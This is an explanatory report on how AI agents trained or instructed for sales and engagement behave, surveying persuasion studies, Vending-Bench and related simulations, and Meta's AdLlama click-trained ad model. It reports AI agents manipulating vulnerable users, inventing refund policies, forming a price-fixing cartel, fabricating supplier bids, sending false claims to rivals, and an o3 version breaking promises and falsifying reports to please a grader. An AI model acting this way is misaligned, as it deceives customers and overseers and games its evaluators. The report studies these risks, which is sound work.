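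Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used reinforcement learning to train models to win approval, such as a thumbs-up, from simulated users. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else.

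For a posting agent, this matters most in replies. The agent has to write one version of a public post for all its readers, but it can tailor a reply to one person, whose earlier messages may reveal that she is worried about her baby. Someone who reads a few dozen of the agent's replies might find nothing wrong with any of them.

Williams and Carroll found that remedies such as continued safety training, or using a second model to filter bad outputs during training, helped in some settings and backfired in others.

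A similar problem soon appeared in a deployed model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, and withdrew it within days. The company later said that a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Williams and Carroll studied the same kind of feedback, though the behaviour they saw was much worse than flattery.

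### Agents told to make a profit

Most sellers will pay to use an existing model and tell it what they want rather than fine-tune one, so it matters how a model behaves when the only thing encouraging it to be dishonest is a sentence in its instructions.

*The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) reports that an ordinary business instruction to "maximize profitability" led models to develop systematic ways of suppressing inconvenient information when profit and safety conflicted. An equally forceful instruction to put safety first produced no comparable shift, which suggests that the models were responding to the goal, not just the forceful wording.

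The most detailed evidence comes from Vending-Bench, a simulation by the AI safety company Andon Labs in which a model runs a vending machine business for a year. Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School worked with the company to study misconduct in the simulation. According to Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble*, they tested 20 commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek v3.2. Each agent started with $500 and a small stock of chips and sodas, and had to find suppliers online, negotiate with them, set prices and handle complaints. Nobody told the agents to break rules or to avoid breaking them. Some worked alone, while others shared a market with three rivals they could email.

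The agents refused refunds by calling defects normal product variation, and invented company policies to avoid processing returns. Three of them also formed a price-fixing cartel, which they named the Bay Street Triumvirate. It broke up when one member found another undercutting the agreed prices.

The refund decisions may be the most relevant part for marketing. The agents had to pay $2 a day to operate, plus a fee for the text they processed, so thinking cost them money. In their reasoning logs, they shifted from weighing refund requests carefully to dismissing most of them, often without review. A posting agent answering hundreds of complaints on a tight computing budget would be in a similar position.

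The Harvard working paper, *Robber Bots*, describes cases without measuring how common they were. Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, measured this only for the emails between rival agents in the same data. Their sample was 2,583 emails that 13 models wrote across 20 simulated years. A language model classified each email, and ordinary software checked the email's factual claims against the simulation's records.

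By this method, 12.6% of the emails contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt at collusion. The figure depends on how strict the test is:

| What counts | Share of emails |
|---|---|
| Any of three AI judges flags the email | 16.6% |
| The main judge flags it | 12.6% |
| All three judges flag it | 7.4% |
| The main judge flags it, leaving out false factual claims | 4.4% |

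False claims made up about 65% of the flagged emails and collusion about 21%. In one collusive email, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that a rival match its prices, including $3.00 for water. The true rate of misalignment may be higher than 12.6%, because in a hand check of 50 emails, the main judge flagged only 57% of those that a researcher considered misaligned.

### Lying or carelessness

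Soltes told Harvard Gazette that the misconduct was deliberate. That seems right for the cartels and for refund refusals where the agent wrote down its reasons, but it is much less clear for false statements. Li and colleagues had summaries of the agents' reasoning for 131 emails with false claims, and the main judge found no stated intention to mislead in any of them. It found such an intention in 33 of 87 emails flagged for other reasons. But the reasoning for 69 emails that had looked innocent showed knowing misrepresentation. The summaries leave out some of the reasoning, so these counts are minimums.

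Carelessness explains many of the false claims, most of which were about past events, such as whether an agent had made a payment. Agents could have checked every one of the 137 false payment claims against their bank records, and in 73% of those cases the agent had looked at the records within the previous simulated day. Giving a marketing agent an accurate product file may therefore not be enough to keep it honest. For example, the jug agent could read that nobody has tested the jug for lead and post a few hours later that it removes lead.

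An agent that had recently received a misaligned email from a rival had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back, which would turn a 10% chance into about 15.5%. Low stock was associated with 1.58 times the odds of misconduct. Falling revenue made no detectable difference, but only 196 emails had enough data to test it. Misconduct also became less common as the simulated year went on, although the researchers had expected the opposite. The agents' weights never changed, so this is weak evidence about agents whose owners keep retraining them on sales.

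*CoffeeBench* (2026) also found that whether misconduct occurred depended on the rival agent as well as on the agent that proposed it. Six agents ran two coffee farms, two roasters and two retailers for 90 simulated days. The researchers gave both roasters the same revenue target and changed only the model running one of them. A safety test of one posting agent by itself could therefore miss what it does once another agent starts provoking it in the replies.

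More capable models are not clearly more or less honest. Among 12 models that Li and colleagues compared, those that earned more when working alone did not send misaligned emails more or less often. Profits have grown, however. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged just over $8,000 in Vending-Bench 2, a newer version of the simulation. In August 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Claude Opus 5 averaged a record $11,182 in a competitive run, in which it also fabricated supplier bids.

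Results in real shops have differed from those in simulations, at least with older models. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that its agents regularly put pleasing customers ahead of profit, and that none made a meaningful profit.

### Which of these acts need only words

A vending agent controls money, stock and prices. An agent that can only post and reply controls none of these, but much of the misconduct has a version that needs nothing else:

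| Conduct in the simulations | What a posting-only agent could do |
|---|---|
| False claims to rivals about payments and goods | Make false claims to the public about a product, its stock or its popularity |
| Fabricated supplier bids | Invent rival buyers or a deadline to hurry a customer |
| Refusing refunds and inventing policies | Tell a customer that a defect is normal or that returns are impossible |
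| Ignoring refund requests | Leave complaints unanswered |
| Fixing prices | Propose a deal to a rival's account, but not change a price |

Only the last item clearly needs more power than the agent has. A customer who reads that returns are impossible may give up on a refund, even though the agent could not have blocked it.

The rates would probably be different for marketing agents that post publicly. The 12.6% figure comes from private emails between competing AI businesses, and most of the false claims in them were about transactions that a marketing agent would have no reason to discuss. A public post also has many readers, some of whom will correct it. But the agents in these simulations were not trained on sales figures, and a posting agent that learns from its results would be under pressure from that training as well as from its instructions.

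### Models that aim for the score

In *Moloch's Bargain*, false claims could spread even if the model did not detect that it was being graded. This differs from reward-seeking, in which a model infers what a grader will reward and aims for that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* found that later versions of OpenAI's o3 sided with the grader more. It also tested whether they would break a promise to please the grader.

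The researchers fine-tuned an early and a late version of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped those preferences. The researchers then gave the model a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could finish the work only by using it.

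| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader wanted the task done | Broke the promise when it believed the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was far more sensitive to what it believed about the grader. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports. In one example, the model recalled that leadership would treat a broken promise as a failure, noted that the grader ran only unit tests, and broke the promise anyway.

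On coding style, the trend was strong in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two. When the researchers set users against leadership, with no grader involved, the results changed comparatively little over training. This makes it less likely that the late version had simply become better at absorbing the documents.

The 9% is encouraging in one respect, because a model that otherwise broke its promise most of the time almost always kept it when it believed honesty would score well. If a model like this ran the jug seller's account, a metric that penalised false claims might greatly improve its posts, as long as the model still believed someone was checking them.

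*Physics of RL* hypothesises, based on a mathematical toy model, that more varied training is more likely to produce reward-seeking, a general habit of working out what the grader wants, and not just a collection of tricks. Suppose, as in the jug example, that each round of training multiplies the odds of a successful behaviour by 1.5. If all 30 rounds are on one product, a trick that suits that product and the general habit both get 30 multiplications, so whichever was more common at the start stays more common. If the 30 rounds cover ten products equally, each trick gets only three multiplications, a factor of about 3.4. The general habit still gets 30, a factor of about 190,000, so it can overtake the tricks even if it was rare at the start.

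By this reasoning, an agent fine-tuned to sell one jug would most likely learn a trick that sells jugs, such as the lead claim, and its owner could find the trick by reading the posts. A marketing company that trains one model on thousands of clients' products should worry more about the general habit, because the model might then make different false claims for every client, mainly where it predicts nobody will check.

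## Persuasion experiments with human participants

Neither simulated customers nor the 38 people who judged sales pitches in *Moloch's Bargain* spent real money. Other researchers have measured how AI persuasion affects real donations, purchases and opinions. Most tested one-on-one conversations with a chatbot that lasted several minutes, so their results apply more directly to an agent's replies than to its posts.

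### Real donations

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared an AI with professional fundraisers. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, and paid them £140 an hour, plus prizes of up to £1,000. The AI was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Each of 2,888 people had a text conversation with a canvasser, the AI, or a chatbot that kept to a neutral topic, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

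Compared with people who had the neutral chat, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The AI was therefore more than three times as effective, though this ratio is rough because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The canvassers also had to type to strangers, and they presumably didn't learn the job that way. Giving away part of an unexpected pound is also much easier than paying $30 for a jug.

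About four and a half months later, the researchers offered the same people another £1 and found no detectable effect of either conversation on how much they gave. This result is not very reassuring about sales, because persuasion only has to last until the customer pays.

The same team ran three experiments on political opinions. The human persuaders included 132 ordinary members of the public, the 87 best performers from a persuasion tournament, 19 canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. After each conversation, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. The AI models moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than the canvassers did.

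The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

### Chatbots that sell

A chatbot can also change which product people choose. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better than the others. Participants used either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

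| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

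The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no bias was given a zero.

Talking to a chatbot had little effect on which books participants chose unless the researchers had told it to persuade. The models then criticized the alternatives as well as praising the sponsored books. Participants were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model raised doubts about the other books or described them without enthusiasm. The models rarely made outright false claims. An agent selling the jug could similarly raise doubts whenever another filter came up, without saying anything false about the jug.

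However, participants were choosing a free book, and it is easier to influence which free book people choose than to get them to buy one. When Salvi and colleagues offered them $1 instead, only 30% to 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in each group that had talked to a persuasive chatbot.

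Sales chatbots seem to increase real purchases. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, report seven randomized experiments at a large international shopping platform. In one, with 44,614 customers who had a question before buying, an AI chatbot raised sales by 16.3%. The control group got an automatic message saying no customer service was available, so the gain may come from answering questions as much as from persuasion. Product returns did not increase.

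In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) reports a much larger trial of Javo, a sales chatbot made by Tannenbaum's own company. Software on 100 websites randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to Javo, to a chatbot running on a general-purpose model, or to no AI. Javo raised revenue per visitor, after refunds and cancellations, by 10.0% compared with no AI. On 20 of the sites, some visitors reached human sales staff instead. Javo sold to 11.26% of the people who engaged with it and the staff to 11.20%, but each Javo conversation cost 1.8% as much as a conversation with staff.

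Like the models in *Moloch's Bargain*, Javo learned from what sold. Its training favoured replies that preceded a purchase, a booking or another sign of progress. But it also included 34,000 examples that taught the model to follow rules, such as not making claims missing from the shop's catalogue. A filter then checked prices, discounts and policy statements before customers saw them. By Tannenbaum's account, returns, complaints and unsupported product claims stayed within limits fixed in advance. Although this is a vendor's report on its own product, it is the best evidence here that training a model on sales need not make it dishonest if it is also trained and checked for honesty.

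### Advertisements made by AI

Advertisements resemble posts more closely, because most people read them without answering. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared ads by AI with ads by human experts. When both tailored their ads to personality traits, 400 participants preferred the AI's 51.1% of the time, effectively a tie. In a second study, 800 participants saw ads built on general persuasive appeals and preferred the AI's 59.1% of the time. The AI did best with appeals to authority (63.0%) and to what other people do (62.5%). An agent can easily fake both kinds of appeal, for example by writing that thousands of parents trust the jug, whether or not any do.

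Those participants didn't buy anything, and the evidence from actual customers is weaker. One of Fang and colleagues' experiments covered 13.7 million people who received marketing notifications on their phones. The comparison group got about 2,000 different messages, mostly written by staff, while the AI wrote nearly 2.7 million. In another experiment, an AI rewrote the titles of Google ads for products on the platform. The researchers report no detectable effect on sales in the advertising experiments, but they count four of their applications, apparently including the notifications, as having positive effects.

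Even with 13.7 million people, the experiment may have been too small, because only about 0.2% of them bought anything on the day studied and only 40% of the AI group received messages written by AI. It could easily have missed a 10% improvement in sales per AI message, according to a rough calculation from the published averages. The model that rewrote the Google titles also had no special training for advertising, unlike the one Meta trained on clicks. In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), ads by teams of people and AI did no better overall on clicks than ads by people alone, though improvements in the text were associated with about 1% more clicks.

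AI-made images have done better. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* describes a study in which ads created entirely by AI drew up to 19% more clicks than ads by human experts. According to Dataiads' *AI Advertising Effectiveness 2025*, a vendor's blog post, the field test covered 105,999 impressions. The average click-through rate in *AI Disguise*, which covers more than 16 billion impressions, was about 0.7%. At that rate, the field test would have produced only about 770 clicks across all its versions, so 19% is a rough estimate.

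*AI Disguise*, which was not a randomized experiment, found that ads with AI-made images outperformed ads with human-made ones only when the images did not look AI-made. An agent that learns from clicks could therefore drift towards posts that pass as human.

### Whether disclosure helps

Telling people that an AI is involved can make ads less effective. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* reports that in the NYU Stern study's field test, ads with an AI label got about 31.5% fewer clicks than unlabelled ads made by humans. Meguellati and colleagues estimated a penalty of 21.2 percentage points when participants correctly identified an ad as AI-made, though people may also be quicker to suspect AI when they dislike an ad.

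The largest reported drop in purchases comes from a 2019 field experiment on loan renewals by Luo and colleagues, which Tannenbaum cites. Telling customers at the start that they were talking to a chatbot cut purchases by more than 79.7%. People may have become more used to chatbots since then. Javo introduced itself as an AI shopping assistant and still raised revenue.

"Sponsored" labels did little in Salvi and colleagues' experiment. With the labels and a warning, 55.5% of people chose what the chatbot was promoting, compared with 61.2% without them. The difference could be due to chance, but a true fall of 12 points would also fit the data. The researchers tested the labelled version a few weeks later on different people, so the comparison is less secure than one within a single experiment.

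So disclosing that an agent is an AI may protect buyers less than one would hope, and may give sellers a reason not to disclose. Whatever the law requires, an agent judged by clicks will tend to do better if readers think it is a person.

### Persuasion and accuracy

In a larger study of what makes political chatbots persuasive, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 people in the UK each talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They then used AI to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models had made. On a sample of these claims, the AI's ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

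The most effective instruction, which told the model to present plenty of facts and evidence, was 27% more persuasive than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. It also made the most persuasive models less accurate. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under the others.

The researchers also tried best-of-N selection, in which a scoring program, trained on earlier conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds, chose among at least 12 drafts. With open models, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Training the same models to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations had no clear effect on persuasion and raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 points. How an agent learns from its successes may therefore matter,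 as well as the metric used to define success.

The false claims were probably a by-product and not the reason people changed their minds. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. The number of claims mattered, whether or not they were accurate. People were also bad at noticing errors. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

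An invented product feature may work differently from a false political claim. One more false statistic about immigration strengthens an argument only slightly, but a false claim that the jug removes lead changes what it is worth to a parent. The political results are therefore more informative about careless errors in an agent's replies than about how well a lie central to the pitch would sell the product.

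### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all these conversations, participants willingly talked with a persuader. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers built a general assistant, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups for another eight weeks. One group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other groups used an ordinary chatbot, and some of those users had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

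The researchers treated one survey question, on a basic income of $1,500 a month, as a hypothetical vote. Eight weeks of covert argument moved the vote by 1 percentage point, which cannot be distinguished from zero, while the open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a scale combining three questions, the covert argument did have a small effect, about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

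Four in ten people in the covert group never saw the argument, even though the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings for it. When the chatbot mentioned basic income, it wrote a median of 54 words about it per conversation, compared with 212 in the open version. People whose habits gave the chatbot more than twice as many chances to bring it up were no more persuaded.

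Timing explains part of the gap, because the researchers measured opinions immediately after the open conversation but often days or weeks after a covert mention. Among people who had given the chatbot a chance to make a covert mention in the previous 24 hours, the covert effect was nearly three times its average, but still under a third of the effect of the open conversation.

Users were also slightly more likely to call the covert chatbot biased and slightly less willing to recommend it, although they used it just as much during the experiment. That reaction matters to a company that wants people to keep using its assistant, but much less to someone running a throwaway marketing account.

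A posting agent also avoids the chatbot's main difficulty, which is having to wait for somebody to bring up water, because it can mention the jug in every post. It faces a similar difficulty when it replies in other people's threads, where an unprompted mention of a filter looks like advertising.

### The Reddit experiment

The experiment closest to what a posting agent does took place on a public forum, without the participants' knowledge. On Reddit's r/changemyview, people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and mark any reply that changes their mind. University of Zurich researchers posted 1,783 AI-written comments there over four months, according to The Decoder. They used 13 accounts, according to heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit*. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that the accounts'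 invented identities included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

One version of the AI had received extra training on comments that had previously changed somebody's mind. Another, which tailored its arguments to the person it was answering, did best, with a success rate of 18%. A draft of the findings rated the AI comments three to six times as persuasive as human ones, according to iAfrica, and stated that users never raised concerns that an AI might have written them.

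These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but excluded those that people later deleted, which left 478 to divide among the versions. The comparison with human commenters was not randomized, because they choose which posts to answer, and they may write only a single careless line. People who post on r/changemyview have also asked for arguments, unlike people who scroll past an advertisement.

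The objections were mostly about ethics. Nobody had asked the forum's users or moderators for consent, and iAfrica reports that the AI's instructions falsely stated that users had consented. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded* called the research flawed and the ethical breach the bigger issue. Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*.

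Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning. According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, Reddit banned the accounts and said it would make formal legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish.

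These accounts needed only the ability to comment. The researchers said that one of them had reviewed every comment for harmful or unethical content before it was posted. Comments from the invented trauma survivor passed that review, so human approval of each post does not guarantee that posts are free of deception if the reviewer accepts the use of invented personas.

### From conversations to posts

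A post is shorter than these conversations, and every reader sees the same text. The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues compared talking with the AI to reading a 200-word message it had written. Conversation was 41% more persuasive with GPT-4o and 52% more with GPT-4.5, so the message had about two-thirds of the effect of conversation. That is a lot for one-way text, but the participants were paid to take part, and 200 words is long for a post.

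Brevity probably reduces the agent's persuasiveness more than the lack of a conversation does. An AI restricted to about 55 words per message had no advantage over coached debaters, so a short post by an AI is unlikely to be much better than one by a good copywriter. The agent's advantage is that it can write thousands of posts for almost nothing and repeat whatever sells.

Giving the models personal information about each participant increased their persuasive effect by less than half a point on average. This suggests that an agent loses little by being unable to tailor public posts to each reader, at least in politics. The agent can still hold a conversation in replies, with someone who has already shown interest.

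The largest difference is attention. Participants in an experiment read what is in front of them, while only about 2% of the people in Fang and colleagues' notification experiment clicked. Low rates can still produce large totals, however. If a post causes 0.1% of a million viewers to buy, the result is

1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 sales

or $30,000 worth of jugs. At Javo's rate of 11.26%, an agent would need almost 9,000 sales conversations to match that, and Javo's customers had already come to a shop.

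The same arithmetic applies to harm. Suppose 0.10% of viewers buy after seeing an honest post and 0.12% buy after seeing a post with the false lead claim, a much smaller advantage than in the earlier example. Only one extra viewer in 5,000 buys because of the claim, but over a million views that is 200 more jugs sold, and many of the other 1,000 buyers may have believed the claim too.

An ordinary experiment could not detect this difference. If 3,160 people, the number Velez and colleagues recruited, were split evenly between the two posts, the expected sales would be 1.6 and 1.9. A researcher would need about 430,000 viewers per post for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A popular account can reach that many people in an ordinary week, so platforms and sellers can measure such effects much more easily than outside researchers can.

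## Results from live platforms tuned for clicks and engagement

Meta has used its audience, which is large enough to measure small differences, to train a language model to write advertisements. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* describes the model, AdLlama, and a ten-week trial of it on Facebook. This is the best public evidence on what happens when a company trains a model on real people's clicks, though paid ads are not quite the same as posts.

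### How AdLlama learned from clicks

AdLlama works inside a Facebook tool called Text Generation. An advertiser types some text, the model suggests variations, and the advertiser picks up to five versions to run. The tool's first model, released in November 2023, learned to imitate a larger language model's rewrites of existing ads, which followed instructions such as "make clear" or "empathize". A second version also learned from rewrites by human contractors. Meta then trained that version on clicks to produce AdLlama.

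The click data came from advertisers who tested several human-written texts for one ad, with the same picture and targeting. The researchers turned these tests into about 7 million preference pairs and marked the text with the higher click-through rate in each pair as the better one. Every text had at least 2,000 views. The comparisons were not perfectly controlled, because Facebook's software was already favouring the texts that did well and may have shown different texts to different people.

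From these pairs the researchers trained a reward model, a program that gives any ad text *y* a score *r*. The scores are fitted so that

P(text 1 gets the higher click-through rate) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(r<sub>1</sub> − r<sub>2</sub>)</sup>)

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a text one point ahead has a 73% chance. On pairs it had not seen, the reward model picked the winner about 57% of the time, not much better than a coin toss. Noise in the data must be part of the reason. If one text has a true click-through rate of 3.3% and another 3.1%, and each gets 2,000 views, the worse one will still get more clicks about a third of the time.

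The language model was then trained to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β KL(π, π<sub>ref</sub>) − α length(y)

where *x* is the advertiser's original text and *y* is the model's variation. The KL term, the same measure as in the bound on best-of-N selection, shows how far the model being trained, π, has moved from a reference model, π<sub>ref</sub>, which is normally the model it started from. The last term discourages long ads, which the model otherwise tended to write. The weights β and α set the strength of the two penalties.

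Neither penalty depends on whether a draft is true. Suppose, as before, that 1% of the starting model's drafts claim that the jug removes lead, and that the reward model scores this claim one point above an otherwise equal draft. Leaving length aside, training that fully reaches the optimum of this formula multiplies the odds of the claim by e<sup>1/β</sup>. The claim's share of drafts rises from 1% to 2.7% if β is 1, and to 60% if β is 0.2. The KL penalty limits drift only by penalizing every change, including a change towards more honest ads.

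The supplement to the paper reports a problem of this kind. The reward score kept rising during training, but after a while the text got worse, with irrelevant or repetitive passages. To avoid this, the researchers used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small amount of human labelling to choose which version of the model to keep. These checks are better at catching incoherent text than false claims. The second reward model also learned from clicks, so it would score a false claim highly if the claim attracted clicks, and a person comparing two ads usually can't tell whether the product does what they promise.

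### The ten-week trial

Between 16 February and 25 April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 US advertisers either AdLlama or the imitation model it was built from. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations. The click-through rate was 6.7% higher in the AdLlama group (p = 0.03), at about 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The true increase could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 13%.

Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations each (19.9 against 16.8), although they did not create more ads. The researchers take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions, but it may also account for some of the 6.7% gain in click-through rate. Facebook shows the variations that perform best, so an advertiser who creates more variations is more likely to have one that does well, even if the average text is no better.

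The researchers describe the gain as a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but they report clicks rather than purchases because purchases are too rare to give a steady signal. If the extra people who clicked were less interested in buying than the other people who clicked, the advertisers gained less than 6.7%.

AdLlama was also much more restricted than a posting agent. It was trained in a single round on old ads that people had written, and it received no data on how its own ads performed. It could learn patterns that already attracted clicks, but it could not try something new and repeat it if it worked, as a posting agent does. The researchers suggest repeated rounds of feedback as a next step, partly because a model could then discover new trends.

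A person also had to choose every text. The jug seller knows that nobody has tested the jug for lead, and could reject a suggestion that said otherwise. It is unknown how often advertisers did this. The rise in variations could mean that they were satisfied with the suggestions or weren't reading them carefully.

Neither the paper nor its supplement reports whether the ads were accurate, which is the study's most important limit. The 57% figure only describes how well the reward model predicts clicks. The closest evidence is a remark in the supplement that the machine-written examples used to train the imitation models contained more hallucinations, meaning invented content, than the human-written ones. The largest field trial of this sort of training therefore shows that training on clicks can produce more clicks, but it leaves open whether false claims also increased, the question El and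 Zou raised in *Moloch's Bargain*. Meta could probably find out with little effort by comparing a sample of AdLlama's variations with the advertisers' original texts.

### Meta's advertising tools in late 2026

Since the trial, Meta has automated much more of the process through Advantage+, its main suite of automated advertising tools. According to *Explaining Advantage+* (Rijo, 2026), the advertiser supplies a goal, a budget, a country and some material, and the system decides who sees which version, where, and at what price. When Meta launched the shopping version in 2022, it said that the system could automatically test up to 150 combinations of material, and that across 15 tests advertisers spent 12% less per purchase than in their usual campaigns.

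Most of the audience settings an advertiser enters are now only suggestions, and the main strict limits left are location and minimum age. In January 2025 Meta also removed an option to exclude people by detailed characteristics, saying that ads performed 22% better without it. This could matter for vulnerable buyers. If frightened new parents are the most likely buyers of the jug, a system told to find buyers will tend to target them, and a seller who would rather not frighten them has few ways to direct the ads to other people.

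In June 2026 Meta announced a tool that comes closer to the posting cycle. *Meta launches advanced AI ad features* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the tool identifies which ads are performing, generates new ones based on them and tests those. Meta described this as "closing the loop between what's performing and what comes next," a step AdLlama lacked. Meta first offered the tool only to selected advertisers and presented it as a shared workspace for human teams, so it is not a fully autonomous agent. *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* (Hale, 2026) reports that advertisers would need to provide only context and guidance. By October, advertisers could also set up campaigns by conversation and turn still pictures into video ads, according to *Meta lança ferramentas e agentes de IA para anunciantes* (Meio & Mensagem, 2026).

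Amazon Ads describes a similar product, a display format that generates ads and keeps adjusting them to the shopper and the results. It reports click-through rates up to 37% higher and conversion rates up to 26% higher. These are Amazon's own best cases and should not be compared with AdLlama's average of 6.7%.

Advertisers also have less control over what runs. With AdLlama, nothing ran unless the advertiser selected it. *Agencies disable Meta's AI creative tools* (Gray, 2026) cites a supervisor at the agency Edge Marketing, who says that several of Meta's AI enhancements are on by default and that Meta can later apply them to ads built before the features existed. *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits* (Rijo, 2026) relays Adweek reports of tools adding links, translations and generated images that advertisers had not requested to live campaigns. At least one agency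 took down running ads to remove the changes.

Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta's AI ads included unapproved discounts*, reported one of these changes. Meta's tools had taken discounts from a shop's website and displayed them in its ads, although the shop had turned promotions off in the ad it copied. The software hadn't invented the discounts, and the advertiser could stop it from adding them with a setting elsewhere. But a real offer can still mislead people if, say, it has expired or applies only to existing customers.

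Responsibility for such mistakes is disputed. Meta's planned terms would have made advertisers "solely responsible" for whatever its AI features created or changed, including features that Meta had switched on. *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* (Tameez, 2026) reported that Meta delayed the terms indefinitely on 5 November 2026 after objections. *Meta pauses planned terms updates, keeps existing rules in place* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reported that the existing rules would continue to apply. Under the earlier wording that Rijo quotes, advertisers were already responsible for AI output when they chose to use the tools.

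### How YouTube and Facebook changed their targets

Companies began training ad-writing models on clicks only recently, but they have ranked feeds by engagement for well over a decade. A ranking system predicts how each user will respond to the available posts and puts the most promising ones at the top. Although it doesn't write posts, its history is still useful because the people who write them learn which posts rank highly.

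YouTube's early recommendations favoured videos that people clicked on, and in 2012 the company switched its emphasis to watch time, the number of minutes people spend watching. Three of its engineers, Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin, explained the reason in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016). Ranking by click-through rate, they wrote, often promotes deceptive videos that viewers don't finish. Their system instead estimated roughly

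expected watch time = P(click) × average minutes watched after a click

Suppose 2% of people click on an honest video and watch for five minutes, while 4.5% click on a misleading one and give up after one minute. The honest video averages 0.10 minutes of watch time each time YouTube shows it and the misleading one 0.045, so ranking by watch time instead of clicks puts the honest video first. The evidence here is one company's account of its own system, but it is an unusually direct admission that optimizing for clicks had rewarded deception. It also shows that a better proxy can help. The jug seller makes a similar change by counting kept sales instead of clicks.

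*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) summarises studies that attribute much of the viewing of extreme videos on YouTube to subscriptions and links from other sites. This suggests that many viewers were looking for such material, whereas many people had earlier suspected YouTube of leading viewers down "rabbit holes" of increasingly extreme videos to increase watch time.

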